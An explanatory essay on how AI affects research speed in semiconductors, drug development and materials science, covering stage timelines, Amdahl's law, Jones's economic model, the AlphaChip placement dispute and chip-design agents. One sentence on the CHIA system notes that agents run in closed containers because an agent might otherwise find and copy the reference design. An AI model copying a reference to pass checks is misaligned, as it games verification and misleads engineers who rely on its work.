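# How AI speeds up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials science, and what that means for competition between states

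## How is research done in chips, biotechnology and materials?

Applied research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials science leads to physical products. Semiconductor engineers design and manufacture chips, the pieces of silicon whose billions of microscopic switches (transistors) do the computing in phones, data centres and weapons. Biotechnologists work with living cells and the molecules inside them, largely to make medicines. Materials scientists look for substances with useful properties, such as lighter alloys or safer battery materials, and for ways to make them in quantity. Researchers in all three fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their work. How much time this saves depends on how the work is done without AI, which involves a lot of waiting.

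### The research cycle

A project in any of these fields repeats a research cycle many times. In each cycle, researchers design a circuit, molecule or alloy, make it, test it, and use the result to decide what to design next. Some cycles take minutes because the making and testing happen in a computer simulation. Others take years because the test is a trial in hundreds of patients. Research teams therefore run as many quick cycles as they can before they commit to a slow one, and much of the planning goes into deciding when to stop simulating and start building.

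### A chip, from specification to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chip design into thirteen stages. Planners first set targets for speed, power use, size and cost, and architects split the chip into blocks. Engineers then write code that describes what every part of the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Verification engineers look for errors in that code by simulating it on millions of random inputs and by proving some of its properties mathematically. Once the code passes, the team stops changing it. Software then translates it into logic gates, finds a position for each gate, draws the wires between them and checks the layout against thousands of manufacturing rules. The programs used for all this are called electronic design automation (EDA). The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out.

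From there, the pace depends on the factory. A wafer passes through thousands of processing steps, and Wong and colleagues give the wait for the first chips as eight to twelve weeks in one passage and three to four months in another. Engineers test these chips for faults and, if they find serious ones, revise the design and send it back to the factory. Volume production starts only after a version passes.

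A leading-edge chip is usually said to take 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million to develop from start to finish. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, gives these figures as common knowledge in the industry rather than as measurements. Verification is the largest single item, taking roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers by one of the main EDA vendors. Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others had to revise the chip and have it manufactured again. A major revision needs new masks, the patterned plates used to project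 the circuit onto the silicon, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for one set at the 2-nanometre generation.

Published estimates of chip design costs deserve some suspicion. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. But Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, points out that the estimate assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and licenses none. No real company is in that position. IBS also cut its estimate for one older generation from about $310 million to $106 million within four years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*. That article still says the headline figures for leading-edge chips are of the right order of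 magnitude.

None of this includes the factory. Most chip designers rent capacity in a plant owned by another company. A leading-edge plant costs more than $20 billion and takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

### A drug, from target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. Chemists and biologists search for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and test them in animals. In the United States, the company then needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start trials in humans. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 uses a larger group to look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger,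 2024), a study for the US health department, gives averages for each stage.

| Stage | Duration (months) | Patients per trial | Chance of passing | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | 31.2 | none | 68% | Computation, laboratory chemistry, animals |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% | People, and how their bodies respond |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% | Recruiting and following patients |
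| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% | The same, on a larger scale |
| FDA review | 16.2 | none | 88.3% | The regulator, and the company's replies to it |

Added end to end, these durations come to a little over twelve years. Companies often start one phase before the previous one ends, though, and with the overlaps that Sertkaya and Berger assume, the total is just under ten. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, cites a longer estimate of 10.5 years counted only from the start of phase 1. In both estimates, clinical trials and regulatory review take far longer than the work before them, and software can do little to make tumours shrink or side effects appear sooner.

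The chances in the table multiply to 8.5%, so about one in twelve candidates that enter the non-clinical stage reaches the market. Failure explains most of the cost. Sertkaya and Berger estimate direct spending on one successful drug at about $173 million in 2018 dollars, including follow-up studies after approval. Adding the failed candidates and the return the money could have earned elsewhere raises the figure to $879 million, with a range from $379 million for anti-infectives to $1.76 billion for pain and anaesthesia drugs. The non-clinical stage accounts for 7% of the direct spending but 40% of the full cost, because a company pays for it many times per success and long before any revenue. An AI tool that only picked better candidates could therefore save a lot of money without shortening any trial.

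### A material, from discovery to industrial use

There is less evidence for materials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology observed in *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) that nobody had a consistent way to measure how long a new material takes to reach the market. The best stage-by-stage figures come from *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2018). These figures are averages of opinions given in interviews by 121 industry experts who do the work themselves.

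A new material takes about ten years to get from the start of discovery to its first use in a commercial product. Discovery and design, in which researchers find a promising substance, takes 2.6 years, development 3.0, manufacturing (working out how to produce the material reliably and at scale) 2.0, and deployment 2.5. Annual spending roughly quadruples from discovery to development, and again from development to manufacturing. Only 29% of projects survive discovery, and companies start 9.8 projects for every material that reaches the market.

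Many people quote longer times. The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) gives 10 to 20 years or more between research results and real-world use. Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society gave the same range to the newspaper Guangming Daily, as Zhan (2026) reports in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"). Part of the difference probably comes from where each count starts and stops.

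Discovery is the stage with the most room for computation, and it takes about a quarter of the ten years. Makers then have to scale up production to kilograms and later to tonnes. They also need certificates, standards, test data and suppliers. According to the National Academy of Engineering, this can take a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars, even for a variation on a known class of material. The experts Scott and colleagues consulted thought that better shared data, models and test methods could cut discovery by almost half, to 1.4 years, and the whole path to 6.6 years. They expected smaller proportional savings in every later stage.

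After its first commercial use, a technology takes more time to spread from its inventors to other firms, sectors and countries, a process called diffusion. An older study by the National Academies found that one material takes at least a decade to displace another completely, and more typically up to 25 years.

Most of a chip project is thinking and computer work done before the design is sent for manufacture (tape-out), whereas drug and materials projects happen mostly in clinics, pilot plants and government offices.

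### Four kinds of AI in the laboratory

The oldest and most common use of AI in research is predicting properties. A model takes a description of a candidate and estimates how it would behave, which avoids the need for a measurement or a slow simulation. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind used a model to propose 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated 380,000 of them stable, as Zhan describes.

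Other models generate candidate designs after a researcher states what the result should do. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested six such programs, which propose where the blocks of a chip should go.

Language-model agents use the models behind chatbots to carry out work in many steps. They plan, run other software, read the output and correct their mistakes. *Design Conductor 2.0* describes an agent that designed an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models, in about 80 hours.

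In a self-driving lab, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a loop in which the software picks the next experiment based on what it has learned so far and writes instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment, and the results update the software's model before the next round. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one such lab, where robots made metal alloy powders and a parallel test rig then measured 30 catalysts in two hours. The scientists there could inspect the model that learned from the results and edit it by hand where their own knowledge of the chemistry was better.

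These four kinds increasingly overlap. Many self-driving labs now use language-model agents as their interface, and *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that connect reading the literature, forming hypotheses, running experiments and analysing data in one loop. Prediction, generation and agents speed up the design and learning parts of the research cycle. Self-driving labs also speed up making and testing, but only at the scale of a laboratory bench, and none of the four kinds recruits patients or builds factories.

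### Speed of what?

Claims that AI makes research "ten times faster" can refer to different quantities. One of these, task speed-up, is how many times faster a single step becomes. Wang and colleagues mention a program that sped up chip placement more than thirtyfold, but placement is only part of one of the thirteen stages. A faster step also doesn't necessarily give a better product. In their tests, Wang and colleagues found that scores on the placement step correlated only weakly with the speed, power use and size of the finished design.

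Cycle time is the calendar time from the start of a project to a usable product. It improves less than the task that speeds up most, because the slow steps remain. It also depends on what counts as the start. OpenAI reported nine months from initial design to tape-out for an AI chip developed with Broadcom, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who visited the company's laboratory, counted about sixteen months from the first hiring. Neither figure is a full cycle time, because both stop at tape-out, before the factory has made any chips.

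Throughput, the number of successful projects finished per year, can rise even if cycle time stays the same. If better-chosen molecules raised the phase 2 pass rate from 36% to 50% and nothing else changed, companies would get about 40% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would still take as long to reach patients.

Adoption means how many teams use a tool and how deeply they use it. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 604 engineers, reports that 82.8% said they used AI beyond pilot projects, under a broad definition that includes older machine-learning methods. Only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work. Respondents also reported that most projects were behind schedule, so high adoption is weak evidence of a shorter cycle time.

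### Why states care

Governments treat these fields as strategic because armies and economies depend on the products and no state can quickly replace a lost source. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off supplies of advanced chips for years, because Taiwan makes most of them and, McKinsey finds, higher wages and slower construction make new plants more expensive in Europe and the United States. Scott and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense is a major buyer of advanced materials for its weapons. Biotechnology provides vaccines and treatments in an epidemic, and it is dual use because some of the knowledge that helps to stop a pathogen can also help to make one. Governments also aim to develop new materials faster. The United States launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011 to develop and deploy materials at least twice as fast and at a fraction of the cost, and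 China set up a programme to halve both time and cost. Zhang told Zhan that, more than a decade later, the world has not generally halved either.

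## Why do slow steps limit the gain from fast ones?

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, four in the laboratory and six in clinical trials, and AI makes the laboratory work four times faster. That work then takes one year and the whole programme takes seven, which makes the programme only 1.43 times faster. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the trials would still take six years, so the programme could be at most 1.67 times faster.

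### The arithmetic

The same calculation works for any project whose stages follow one another. If stage *i* takes a share *sᵢ* of the original time and becomes *aᵢ* times faster, it now takes *sᵢ*/*aᵢ* of the original time. The sum over all stages gives the new length as a fraction of the old one, and the speed-up of the whole is the inverse:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i/a_i}$$

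For the drug programme, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4/4 + 0.6/1) = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Speeding up only a part that takes a share *s* of the original time can make the whole at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, even if that part becomes instant.

Published stage lengths put the limit on the overall speedup in the same range. In Sertkaya and Berger's figures, the non-clinical stage takes about 21% of development time, so making it instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.27. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of a class of cancer drugs, includes more early work. It counts 5.5 years of discovery and preclinical testing out of 13.5, which raises the limit to about 1.7. For materials, the estimates that Scott and colleagues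 collected imply a speedup of about 1.35 if discovery were instant.

Further progress on the fast part soon saves little time. Once the laboratory work in the example takes one year, doubling its speed again saves six months. Halving the length of the trials would save three years, as much as the original fourfold speed-up did. With the fourfold speed-up and the shorter trials, the programme would take four years, making it 2.5 times faster than it was originally.

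The formula describes the cycle time of one project, but throughput also depends on capacity. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of a cotton mill whose packaging machine already runs at its limit. Automating the weaving saves the owner money, but the mill ships no more cloth. Likewise, if laboratories produced four times as many drug candidates but hospitals could run no more trials, most of the extra candidates would have to wait.

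### Fewer failures instead of faster steps

A company can also raise its throughput by failing less often. If one programme in five succeeds instead of one in ten, it has to run half as many for each approved drug.

In drug development, raising clinical success rates would probably help more than making individual steps faster. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, compared improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage and found that clinical success rates mattered most. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a newer analysis, written jointly with Bender and others, in which improvements around phase 2 helped most. Yet much AI work goes into a much earlier step, finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for it.

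Small improvements compound when a candidate has to pass many steps. Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate at every step from 30% to 24% would halve the total cost of a project. Each step's pass rate rises only from 70% to 76%, but almost twice as many candidates survive eight steps. Szalay adds that in the earliest phases, running fewer experiments saves more than reducing failures does.

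A faster test can even be worth very little if its results say little about patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug research as a series of filters. It starts with *A* candidates that a regulator would eventually approve and a far larger number *U* that it would not. Each filter passes some share of the good candidates (the true positive rate, TPR) and some share of the bad ones (the false positive rate, FPR). After three filters the ratio of good to bad is:

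$$Q = \frac{A}{U}\times\frac{TPR_1}{FPR_1}\times\frac{TPR_2}{FPR_2}\times\frac{TPR_3}{FPR_3}$$

If there is one good candidate for every thousand bad ones, and three successive filters each pass 80% of the good and 10% of the bad, about one survivor in three is good. If each filter passes 20% of the bad instead, only about one in seventeen is. Faster screening lets a company start with more candidates and use a stricter cutoff, but if the test is poor, a stricter cutoff mostly selects molecules that score well on the test, whether or not they are good candidates.

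Scannell and Bosley measured the quality of a test by the correlation between its results and what later happens in patients. In their simulations, raising that correlation by 0.1 could offset a tenfold, sometimes a hundredfold, difference in the number of candidates screened. Many people in the industry would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or unknowable. This sensitivity would help explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. The explanation is a hypothesis, since nobody measured the correlations over that period, but the history alone is a reason to doubt that a large task speed-up will increase the number of approved drugs.

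### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the slow steps as given. In practice a laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds an economic model that allows for this. Research consists of many tasks. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of them, and people do the rest. The rate of progress depends on the output *r(j)* of every task *j*:

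$$\dot Z = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta},\qquad \theta<0$$

*Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a certain cancer or the number of transistors on a chip, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises. The output of a task is the amount of machinery or labour that goes into it, multiplied by its productivity:

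$$r(j) = \begin{cases} m(j)\,x(j) & \text{if a machine does the task}\\ H\,l(j) & \text{if a person does it}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* and *l* are the amounts of machinery and labour, and *m* and *H* are their productivities. How much AI helps then depends on the share γ of tasks that machines can do, their average productivity *M* at those tasks, and the strength θ of the bottlenecks.

The parameter θ determines the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In another example from Inference Magazine, taxis and the London Underground are close substitutes, so if taxis become cheap, people take more taxis and fewer trains. Weaving and packaging are complements, because extra weaving doesn't package the cloth. Formally, the elasticity is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In Jones's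 equation it equals 1/(1 − θ), so a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks.

The expression in square brackets is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their ordinary average (θ = 1) also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean (θ = −1) stays below 2. The overall speed in Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts.

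For a small improvement in machines, the model gives a simple answer: progress speeds up in proportion to the machines' share *s* of research spending. People account for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves at most a third for machines. Making them 10% more productive therefore speeds up progress by about 3%. If the machines become infinitely productive, and people go on doing only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today, the rate of progress rises by a factor of:

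$$\left[\rho\,(1-s)\right]^{-1/b},\qquad b=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}$$

With *s* at one third and θ at −1, the ceilings are:

| What becomes infinitely productive | Ceiling on the speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do today | 1.44 |
| All the tasks machines do today | 2.25 |
| These, plus 25% of today's human tasks | 4 |
| These, plus 50% of today's human tasks | 9 |
| These, plus 90% of today's human tasks | 225 |

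Amdahl's law would give 1.5 for the second row, since a third of the work becomes instant. Jones's figure is the square of that. The laboratory gains once because the machine tasks no longer cause delays, and again because it can spend the money it saves on the tasks that still do. The second gain depends on whether more money can speed up those slow steps. Extra money can hire chemists or open another trial site, but it can't make a five-year survival rate available after two years. The lower figure is the better guide for steps that money can't speed up.

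The table also shows why the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. However intelligent AI becomes, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until it takes over about half of the human tasks. Once it does 80% of them, Jones calculates, machines need to become only about ten times more productive to achieve this. Jones borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that people should ask how much, and how soon, being smarter helps with a task. In the model, these returns shrink as machines improve, because the remaining steps account for a growing share of the cost. They also differ between fields. Very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly every task there is thinking, but it might add rather little to drug development, where experiments are a large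 share of the tasks.

All this depends on θ. In an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. But their estimates come from variation in the people on a team, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor. This is persuasive evidence about computers as economists have used them so far, but weaker evidence about machines that can also take over most of an economist's other tasks, as in the lower rows of the table.

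### Ideas that get harder to find

The ceilings in the table apply at the moment AI improves. Whether the gain lasts depends on φ, which describes whether each advance makes the next one harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones (not the Jones cited earlier) and colleagues (2017) found that it usually does. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

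Chips are their best-known case. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held steady from 1971 to 2014. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The figure depends on which firms and spending one counts, and industry-wide estimates range from an 8-fold to a 26-fold decline in productivity. For medicines, research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the yearly number of new drugs showed little trend. Productivity fell to an eleventh of its starting level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth by 2014. That measure counts every new drug equally, regardless of how much it helps patients.

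A decline of 6.8% a year halves research productivity in about ten years. If AI doubled the output of chip researchers once and then stopped improving, the industry could keep its old pace for about ten years without adding researchers. By then the decline would have cancelled the gain. If the industry used the doubling to speed up instead, it would reach the harder problems sooner. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity fell so steeply in semiconductors because research there expanded so quickly. A lasting acceleration therefore needs AI that keeps improving or taking over more tasks.

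In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms that increased their patenting also still raised their productivity by about as much as before, but the growth that patents did not account for had declined. If they are right, gains from AI in finding ideas need not fade as quickly, but more ideas would not fix whatever else is slowing firms down. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, though, because a firm can patent a small step as easily as a large one. The study also covers the whole economy, so it doesn't overturn the specific figures for chips.

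### Can the slow steps be changed?

One objection is that researchers could shorten the six years of trials in the example by redesigning the slow steps, running them side by side or replacing them with simulations.

US agencies are trying the first of these. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that report safety signals and results to the regulator as they come in. The agency believes this could remove most of the usual gap between the end of one phase and the start of the next. Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said the plan could save "months, if not years" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI*, 2026). In September the health research agency ARPA-H went further with SURPASS, a five-year programme that will fund teams to run trials without separate phases and with fewer patients, analyse data during the trial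 and automate paperwork (Owens, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, 2026). Programme manager Daria Fedyukina sees no reason why trials couldn't take half the time or less and cost a tenth as much, but she also said it was hard to put a number on the savings. These are targets, and the programme has only just begun to ask for proposals.

The time such changes can save depends on how the six years are spent. Suppose one year goes to gaps between phases, two to recruiting patients, and three to treating and observing them. Closing the gaps saves a year, and recruiting twice as fast saves another. Together with the faster laboratory work, this shortens the programme from ten years to five. So the objection holds for organisational delays, but not for the three years of treatment and observation, whose length, as Shaywitz points out, depends on the disease.

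Running steps side by side saves time when the later step doesn't need the result of the earlier one. When it does, starting early risks wasted work. Only about 36% of drugs pass phase 2, so a company that began every phase 3 trial before the phase 2 results were in would waste nearly two thirds of them. If AI picked better candidates, fewer of those trials would be wasted, so a higher success rate can also shorten programmes by making it less risky to start early. A laboratory can also expose a hundred coatings to salt water at once and learn a hundred times as much, but a one-year corrosion test still takes a year.

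Simulation can replace a slow test if researchers know that the quick result predicts the slow one. Chip engineers are fairly well placed to know this because people designed the parts of a circuit and can measure how each behaves, although most custom chips still need a second manufactured version. It is much harder for drug developers, who would like to replace years of observation with a biomarker, a measurement that changes early, such as a protein level in the blood. To find out whether a biomarker predicts recovery, somebody first has to follow patients until they recover or don't, usually in several trials. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at the drug company Merck, recalls that teams needed a lot of validation before they would stop a project because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept a biomarker in place of the real outcome is harder still. A company that pays for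 this work also helps its competitors, who can use the same biomarker for their own drugs, so Shaywitz expects that public funders, disease foundations and industry consortia may have to pay for much of it.

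## How much faster does AI make chip design?

AI agents can now take a small processor from a page of requirements to a finished layout in half a day. For large commercial chips, the gain is smaller and much harder to measure, because nobody designs the same chip both with and without AI.

### What AI does at each step

A project starts with a specification, and language-model agents can now write much of it. The first version of Design Conductor, an agent built by the start-up Verkor, needed measurable requirements. The paper *Design Conductor* reports that when the requirements didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. The second version, which uses models released in April 2026, can start from a rough concept and write the detailed specification itself.

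Agents write a chip's logic code much as they write software, and they can rewrite it easily. Verkor's agent designed one encryption circuit for two kinds of chip and gave it a different internal structure on each. *Design Conductor 2.0* notes that this kind of restructuring takes human engineers considerable effort and invites errors. But agents sometimes reason about circuits as if they were software. The first version of Verkor's agent once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster, which is wrong for hardware, and it corrected itself only after reading the timing reports.

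Verification takes about half of project time, so it matters most for the overall speed. Agents write test programs, run them on a simulated version of the chip and compare the results with a trusted reference. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents add features to an existing open-source processor. The researchers then checked that the modified processor could run a standard set of programs totalling more than 25 trillion instructions. Their system can also run agents in closed software containers, partly because an agent might otherwise find the reference design and copy it.

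Agents do not make the tests run faster. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) supervised agents that turned a very simple processor into a much faster one. One full-length performance test took 3.9 hours in simulation. Itoh and Kadomoto cut this to 24.5 minutes by loading each candidate design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Shorter tests were even quicker, but one misled the agents. A change to the part of the processor that predicts what a program will do next saved time over 10 rounds of the test but made the processor about 10% slower over 8,000 rounds. The slowdown began at round 238, when the processor entered a state it could not leave.

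In synthesis, software turns the code into logic gates, and the result depends on many settings that engineers learn to choose from experience. Verkor's agent tried these settings systematically. Its version of a circuit that adds numbers reached a clock rate of 896 MHz against a target of 800 MHz. This was faster than the FPGA maker's own version, though it used slightly more logic. Placement and routing come next, and AI researchers have worked on placement for longer than on most other steps.

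Small designs have also reached tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents went from empty code repositories to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The chip went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share. A company that pays for its own masks will want to check its design for much longer.

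### How reinforcement learning places blocks

A large chip contains hundreds of macros (big rectangular blocks such as memory arrays) and up to millions of much smaller logic cells. The position of the macros affects wire length, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in Nature, later named AlphaChip, that learns to place macros by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely.

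AlphaChip first divides the chip area into a grid and bundles the small cells into clusters. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, another program positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The software can now score the layout. A true score would require hours of further work with commercial tools, so AlphaChip uses a quick substitute, the proxy cost, and the reward is its negative:

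$$\text{reward} = -\,(W + \lambda D + \gamma C)$$

*W* stands for wire length, *D* for how densely parts crowd together and *C* for congestion, meaning too many wires competing for the same space. The weights λ and γ are usually between 0.5 and 1. The wire length is itself an estimate, because nobody has drawn the wires yet. For each group of connected points, the program takes the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height:

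$$\text{HPWL} = (\max_i x_i - \min_i x_i) + (\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)$$

Three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), for example, need an estimated 3 + 4 = 7 units of wire.

The network places hundreds of macros before it receives any reward, so it needs many attempts to learn. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out this weakness. Google addresses it by pre-training the network on other chip blocks. On an open-source processor called Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained one produced in six.

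### The AlphaChip dispute

The Nature paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. Google has used it in products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of the TPU, Google's AI chip, 15 in another and 25 in a third, plus seven in Axion, a data-centre processor. It also describes a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which engineers judged layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied.

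Outsiders could not check this, because Google did not release the TPU blocks. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, therefore rebuilt the missing parts of the software and tested the method on public designs. In their first results, from 2023, the method did worse than both commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

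Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, drew on this work and on an unpublished internal Google study in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Several of his objections concern speed. The Nature paper reported that design time fell from "days or weeks to hours", but gave no times for individual designs and did not specify whether the "days or weeks" included waiting or changes to the design. The six hours excluded pre-training and covered only the macros, whereas competing programs place every component. Markov adds that the paper gave results for only five blocks and did not describe the human designers' skill or effort.

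AlphaChip's inventors replied that the San Diego team had not tested it as published. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to judging a Go program that has not been trained on any games. It had also used 26 processes to collect training experience where Google used 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped some training runs too early, and its test chips used older 45- and 12-nanometre technology. These were reasonable objections to the 2023 results.

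The San Diego team then repeated the work with most of these points in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised in late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. They used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept eight graphics processors, citing Google's statement that this setup gives good results. The table shows their results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in a 7-nanometre technology. The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, so lower is better.

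| Method | Total wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 hours |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 6.7 | 590 | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 6.1 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip did better on the smaller Ariane processor, where it had better timing than simulated annealing and the commercial program in two of three technologies. But the commercial program used the least wire in eight of the nine combinations of design and technology, and simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own proxy cost in most cases. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology, AlphaChip needed the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 and the commercial program fewer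 than three.

The proxy cost is part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that, among good layouts of Ariane, it had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the final wire length but only 0.09 with the timing shortfall (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). Wang and colleagues also found weak correlations using their benchmark, ChiPBench. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since chatbots learn by guessing the next word. That is a fair general point, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to meet a timing target.

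None of the parties is neutral. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten. Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and co-wrote the unpublished Google study. He also cites fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues reject the allegations and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence. Nature investigated the paper, published an addendum by its authors in 2024 and removed the warning it had attached.

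Both sets of results can be right. AlphaChip may work well on TPU blocks, since it trained on them and Google's engineers kept choosing its layouts for more of them. On public designs it has been slower than the alternatives, and its layouts have usually been no better. Even on Google's account, the effect on a whole project is modest. Saving three weeks of placement shortens an 18-month project by about 4%, although a team that has to redo the placement many times would save more.

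### From 219 words to a processor

Language-model agents could matter more than a better placement program because they are meant to handle the whole design flow. In March 2026 Verkor reported that its agent Design Conductor had turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help. The processor runs at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the team's target of 1.6 GHz. On CoreMark, a small standard benchmark, it scores close to an Intel Celeron laptop chip that Verkor dates to 2011.

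The agent began with a written design proposal and checked it by tracing example programs through the processor cycle by cycle. It then wrote and tested each module, assembled the modules and ran programs on a simulation of the processor. It compared the result of each instruction with that of Spike, a program that imitates a correct processor of this type. When a register held the wrong number in one test, the agent wrote a script to search the recorded signals and found that the processor had failed to discard an instruction it had already fetched before a jump in the program. Once the tests passed, the agent used timing reports to make the design faster. It developed several variants into finished layouts and compared them.

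Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compared the 12 hours with the usual 18 to 36 months and called the result orders of magnitude faster. But the longer schedule is for a far larger chip that works in silicon. Verkor's processor handles one instruction at a time in five simple stages and covers less than 0.003 square millimetres, excluding its memory caches. The team checked it in simulation and laid it out with an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, but did not have it manufactured. Engineers have also published many open-source processors of this kind, so similar designs may have been in the language models' training data.

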